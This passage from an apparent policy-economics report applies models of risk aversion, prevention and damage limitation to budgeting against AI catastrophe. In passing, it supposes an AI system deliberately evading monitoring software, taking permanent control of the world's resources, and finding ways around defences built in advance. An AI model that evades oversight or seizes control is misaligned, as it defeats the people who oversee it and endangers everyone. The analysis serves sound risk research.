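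Policy researchers often sort measures differently from economists. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes changing how developers build and release AI from adapting society to it. Adaptation can be prevention in the economists' sense. A bank that repairs its software before AI-assisted hackers find the flaw has adapted to AI and made a break-in less likely. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), which covers biological threats, has separate chapters on prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. As its title suggests, resilience may also prevent attacks, because people may be less inclined to attack a country that would suffer little harm.

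Whether a measure counts as prevention or damage limitation also depends on which loss one has in mind. A vaccine stockpile limits the damage from an engineered pandemic without making one less likely. But if it saves lives, it might make extinction less likely, in which case it counts as prevention against extinction.

### Lee's model of combined measures

Kangoh Lee studied measures that do both. Lee (1998), in *Risk Aversion and Self-Insurance-cum-Protection*, found that the effect of greater risk aversion depends on how spending changes the probability and the size of the loss. In the two-state model, a person now maximises

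$$p(e)\,u(w-e-\ell(e))+(1-p(e))\,u(w-e),$$

where both $p$ and $\ell$ fall as spending rises. Let $s=-\ell'(e)$ be the amount by which the last dollar reduces the loss. Pure prevention has $s=0$.

As before, take a more risk-averse person with utility $k(u)$, scaled so that the two people's utilities agree in both states. At the less risk-averse person's best level of spending, one more dollar changes the other person's expected utility by

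$$(1-p)\,u'(G)\,[\,1-k'(u(G))\,]+p\,(s-1)\,u'(B)\,[\,k'(u(B))-1\,].$$

Both square brackets are positive. If $s$ is above one, the whole expression is positive, and the more risk-averse person spends more no matter how likely the loss is.

If $s$ is below one, a probability threshold remains, but it is higher than for pure prevention, with the odds divided by $1-s$. For two people with $\gamma=2$ and $\gamma=4$ who would have 100 without the loss and 10 with it, the threshold is about 0.6% for pure prevention, 1.1% if the last dollar also reduces the loss by 50 cents, and 5.4% if it reduces the loss by 90 cents. Even a measure that mainly lowers the probability can therefore appeal more to cautious people if it also limits the damage somewhat.

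Lee's condition is not enough when there are many possible losses. Courbage and colleagues explain that spending must also leave people better off in all the unfavourable outcomes and worse off only in the favourable ones. Monitoring software that catches ordinary AI failures but not a system that deliberately evades it would fail this test, because people would have paid for the software and still face the worst outcome.

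Peter and Zhang (2026), in *Risk aversion, prudence and self-insurance-cum-protection*, show that prudence lowers spending on combined measures, as it does for pure prevention in the one-period model. The effect of risk aversion again depends on whether the probability of loss is above or below a threshold. Repeating Eeckhoudt and Gollier's comparison with a risk-neutral person gives a threshold of $1/(2-s)$, where $s$ is the amount by which the last dollar spent reduces the loss, in dollars. The threshold is 50% for pure prevention ($s=0$) and 100% when $s=1$.

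Prudence has the opposite effect when people pay early and their future income becomes riskier. *Precautionary Self-Insurance-cum-Protection* (Wong, 2016) finds that prudent people spend more on measures that reduce both the probability and the size of a loss. If the added risk is proportional to income, this result requires relative prudence above 2, which under power utility means a $\gamma$ above 1. If AI makes future incomes less predictable, that is a reason to spend more on such measures. However, Wong's model leaves out saving, which can weaken or reverse the effect.

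Some safety measures achieve nothing until spending reaches a minimum. For example, a backup power network is of little use to a hospital if it can't keep the hospital running. Many older proofs don't cover such cases, because expected utility may then have several peaks. In *Risk Aversion and Optimal Prevention*, Zhang, Peter and colleagues prove that even in these cases, greater risk aversion always raises spending on damage limitation. Their proofs for prevention and for combined measures need further conditions.

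### Dividing a fixed budget

What follows is inference from theorems about simple losses of money or life, which economists did not develop with AI in mind.

If an AI catastrophe would leave survivors who need resources, greater risk aversion is a firm reason to spend more on limiting the damage, provided that the measures work reliably and help in the worst cases. It is a reason to spend more on prevention only if the remaining probability of catastrophe is below the threshold, which can be under 1% when the loss is nearly total. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, greater risk aversion always favours spending more on prevention, as long as people bear the cost only if they survive. In that case, damage limitation is useful only if it can keep some people alive.

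These statements concern how much to spend on each kind of measure. The answer is simpler for a government that has already fixed its total budget and only has to divide it. Suppose it spends $x$ on prevention and $y$ on damage limitation, and every catastrophe would leave survivors. Wealth without a catastrophe, $G$, is the same however the government divides the money. The best division therefore makes

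$$p(x)\,[\,u(G)-u(G-\ell(y))\,]$$

as small as possible. A dollar of prevention lowers this product by the same percentage whatever the utility function. A dollar of damage limitation lowers it by a fraction

$$\frac{-\ell'(y)\,u'(B)}{u(G)-u(B)},$$

where $B=G-\ell(y)$. This fraction is larger for a more risk-averse government, because concavity makes $k(u(G))-k(u(B))$ smaller than $k'(u(B))\,[u(G)-u(B)]$. Such a government therefore always puts at least as large a share of a fixed budget into damage limitation. There is no probability threshold, and prudence makes no difference.

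The possibility of extinction can reverse this result. In the hypothetical case below, people have 100 after funding the whole budget, and survivors of a catastrophe would have 10 without any spending on damage limitation. Spending half the budget on prevention halves the probability of catastrophe, and spending all of it cuts the probability by two thirds. Damage limitation reduces the loss by the same proportions, but it cannot prevent extinction, which people consider as bad as living on 10. The table shows the calculated share of the budget that should go to damage limitation, which doesn't depend on the initial probability of catastrophe.

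| Share of catastrophes that kill everyone | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=4$ | $\gamma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 63% | 73% | 86% | 100% |
| One in ten | 41% | 49% | 45% | 24% | 7% |
| Half | 12% | 20% | 18% | 11% | 4% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If one catastrophe in ten would kill everyone, a society with $\gamma=4$ should put 24% of its budget into damage limitation instead of 86%. The first money spent on survivors lifts them well above the level that people consider as bad as extinction. After that, a very cautious society worries mostly about extinction, which only prevention can make less likely. Damage limitation would get a larger share if people thought extinction less bad, or if it could save some people in the worst catastrophes.

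### How damage limitation affects the case for prevention

As in the two-state model, limiting the damage usually makes prevention less valuable. Someone with $\gamma=2$ and wealth of 100 would pay 3.51 to halve a 2% chance of losing 90. If another measure had already halved the loss to 45 at no cost to them, they would pay only 0.79 to halve the chance.

Very cautious people can instead be willing to pay more to prevent a smaller loss, because they would need the money less urgently after it. With $\gamma=10$, willingness to pay rises from 0.74 to 3.54 when the loss falls from 90 to 45.

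Bougherara, Nauges and colleagues (2026) study the same interaction in farming. In their model, farmers first decide how much to reduce the chance of a pest infestation, then how much pesticide to apply. These decisions are substitutes in most cases, and under some conditions more risk-averse farmers use more pesticide and do less to prevent infestations. But in simulations based on data from French crop producers, costs and beliefs about the risk affect these decisions more than risk aversion does. The same may be true of AI safety, where estimates of costs and risks differ far more widely than the usual estimates of $\gamma$.

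Damage limitation that only helps the survivors of lesser catastrophes does not weaken the case for preventing extinction. A country with large food reserves would lose at least as much from extinction as a country without them.

### Countries that cannot buy insurance

A country generally can't buy market insurance against a national disaster, so its government has to rely on prevention and damage limitation. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, show how separate government agencies can get the balance wrong. Their example is an island that floods every other year without dikes, every 6 years with 6-foot dikes, and every 11 years with 15-foot dikes. The island also stores food for flood years. Dikes reduce the amount it must set aside each dry year to have 60 pounds available in a flood, from 60 pounds without dikes to 12 pounds with the lower dikes and 6 pounds with the higher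 ones.

Now suppose one agency builds dikes and another stores food. If storage is available at a fair price without diminishing returns, the food agency stores enough to make people equally well off in wet and dry years. If the dike agency ignores the savings on food storage, it then sees no benefit from making floods less likely and builds no dikes. If it counted those savings, it would keep building until the last dollar spent lowered the average loss by a dollar.

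Ihori and McGuire call this self-inflicted moral hazard and conclude that governments give too little attention to reducing the chance of disaster. They suggest that a central authority could calculate both budgets, or that one agency could choose first, knowing how the other would respond. Their conclusion that prevention falls to zero is too strong for most real disasters, because it depends on damage limitation fully compensating for the loss. If a flood still leaves people worse off, the dike agency has some reason to build, so the likely result is too little prevention rather than none.

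The argument also applies better to repeated disasters than to a single one. Ihori and McGuire think Ehrlich and Becker were wrong to treat the cost of damage limitation as independent of the probability of loss, because preparing for a famine every 7 years costs more than preparing for one every 25. That is true if a country can build up reserves gradually between famines. But reserves against a one-off AI catastrophe have to be ready before it happens, and filling a warehouse costs the same whether the chance of needing it is 1% or 10%. Better alignment research would therefore save less on these reserves than dikes save on food reserves by making famines rarer.

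### Who pays and who benefits

AI developers make many of the decisions about prevention but would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe. When a developer spends the amount that is best for itself, one more dollar would leave its expected utility unchanged. If other people would also lose $E$ in the catastrophe, that dollar would give them an expected benefit of $-p'(e)E$. The developer therefore spends less than would be best for everyone together, whatever its attitude to risk.

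Suppose a catastrophe would cost a developer \$10 billion and everyone else \$1 trillion. Lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth \$100 million to the developer if it is risk-neutral, and \$10 billion to everyone else. If the reduction costs \$500 million, the developer won't pay for it, although the benefit to others is twenty times the cost. Greater risk aversion might make the developer willing to pay more, or less if the loss would nearly bankrupt it. Either way, it would still ignore the harm to others.

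Liability law can make developers pay for some of that harm, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues devote an appendix to liability for the biological risks of AI models. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue after an extinction. For catastrophes whose damage would far exceed a company's assets, governments would need other tools, such as safety requirements that apply before release.

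Carelessness by one developer can also weaken the others' reasons to be careful. Courbage and colleagues describe a 2008 model by Howard Kunreuther and Alexander Muermann in which people can suffer a loss because others failed to take precautions. If they can't coordinate, everyone does too little prevention. To apply this to AI, suppose ten developers could each independently cause the same catastrophe, and nine of them each have a 5% chance of doing so. The probability that none of the nine causes it is 63%, so for the tenth developer, not causing the catastrophe itself is worth only 63% as much as it would be if the others were perfectly safe.

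Kunreuther and Muermann found that limiting insurance coverage through deductibles, which make the insured person pay the first part of any loss, can partly correct the underinvestment. The corresponding policy for AI would make developers bear a substantial share of the losses they cause, even when they have insurance or a government guarantee.

Free riding occurs between countries too. Ihori and McGuire consider two allies that both benefit from whatever either one spends. If richer countries want to spend less on protection, one ally's contribution makes the other effectively richer, and the other cuts its own spending. This can end with one country providing all the protection, or with one providing all the prevention and the other all the damage limitation. Ihori and McGuire see something like this in the US-Japan alliance, where American forces mainly make an attack less likely and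 Japanese forces mainly reduce the harm if one occurs. In either case, total spending is too low. But richer countries also have more to lose, and if that makes them want more protection, as Peter found plausible for households, these extremes are less likely.

Some kinds of damage limitation suffer less from free riding because their benefits are local. A hospital that buys a generator protects its own patients, whereas a developer that makes its AI safer protects people worldwide. Public money and regulation are therefore likely to matter most for prevention and for shared forms of damage limitation, such as vaccine development. *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone* (Walther, 2026) similarly concludes that society cannot rely on a handful of technology companies to prevent a catastrophe.

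### The debate over resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, should become central to managing AI risks. They call it "the most neglected component today" in a portfolio of defences that also includes alignment. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society can't depend on aligning every model or keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. They also think the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI capabilities, will determine how fast society is transformed, which would give institutions more time to adapt.

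Failures of testing strengthen the case for spending on damage limitation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If tests before release can miss faults in a fairly simple tool, they may also miss dangerous behaviour in a far more capable system, and society will need a way to cope with the consequences.

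Calling resilience "neglected" may understate its funding. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged \$25 billion for societal resilience. But that label is broad, and it is unclear from the total how much will go towards limiting damage from AI.

Other people put prevention first because they think humanity could not recover from losing control of advanced AI. If AI systems took permanent control of the world's resources, people might survive but be unable to use their food reserves, savings or backup power. The models' results depend on whether resources are still useful after the loss, so a permanent loss of control could resemble extinction even if nobody died. A capable AI might also find ways around defences built in advance. Damage limitation would then be unreliable, and greater risk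 aversion would no longer be a clear reason to spend more on it.

Concern about acting too late has led some researchers to call for slower AI development. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) describes an open letter in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asks employees of leading AI companies to consider leaving. Scott links the letter to efforts to slow the release of increasingly unsafe models, which would give more time to develop safer designs and better regulation. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but criticise people who treat slower progress in capabilities as the main way to keep society safe.

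Much of this disagreement is about which catastrophes are likely. EconoTimes' *Cyber attacks?* (2026) reports that cyberattacks and bioterrorism are among the dangers that worry Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The case for resilience is strong for both, because they would usually leave survivors whom backup systems and medical reserves could help. But in the hypothetical budget above, a society with $\gamma=4$ would spend about three quarters of its money on prevention even if the chance that a catastrophe would be irreversible were only one in ten.

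That result assumes prevention works as well as damage limitation. If each dollar of prevention were only a tenth as effective as assumed, the same society should spend 44% of its budget on damage limitation instead of 24%, and a society with $\gamma=2$ should spend its whole budget on it. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore accept that some AI catastrophes would be irreversible and still favour resilience, if they could show that money spent on prevention achieves much less than money spent on resilience.
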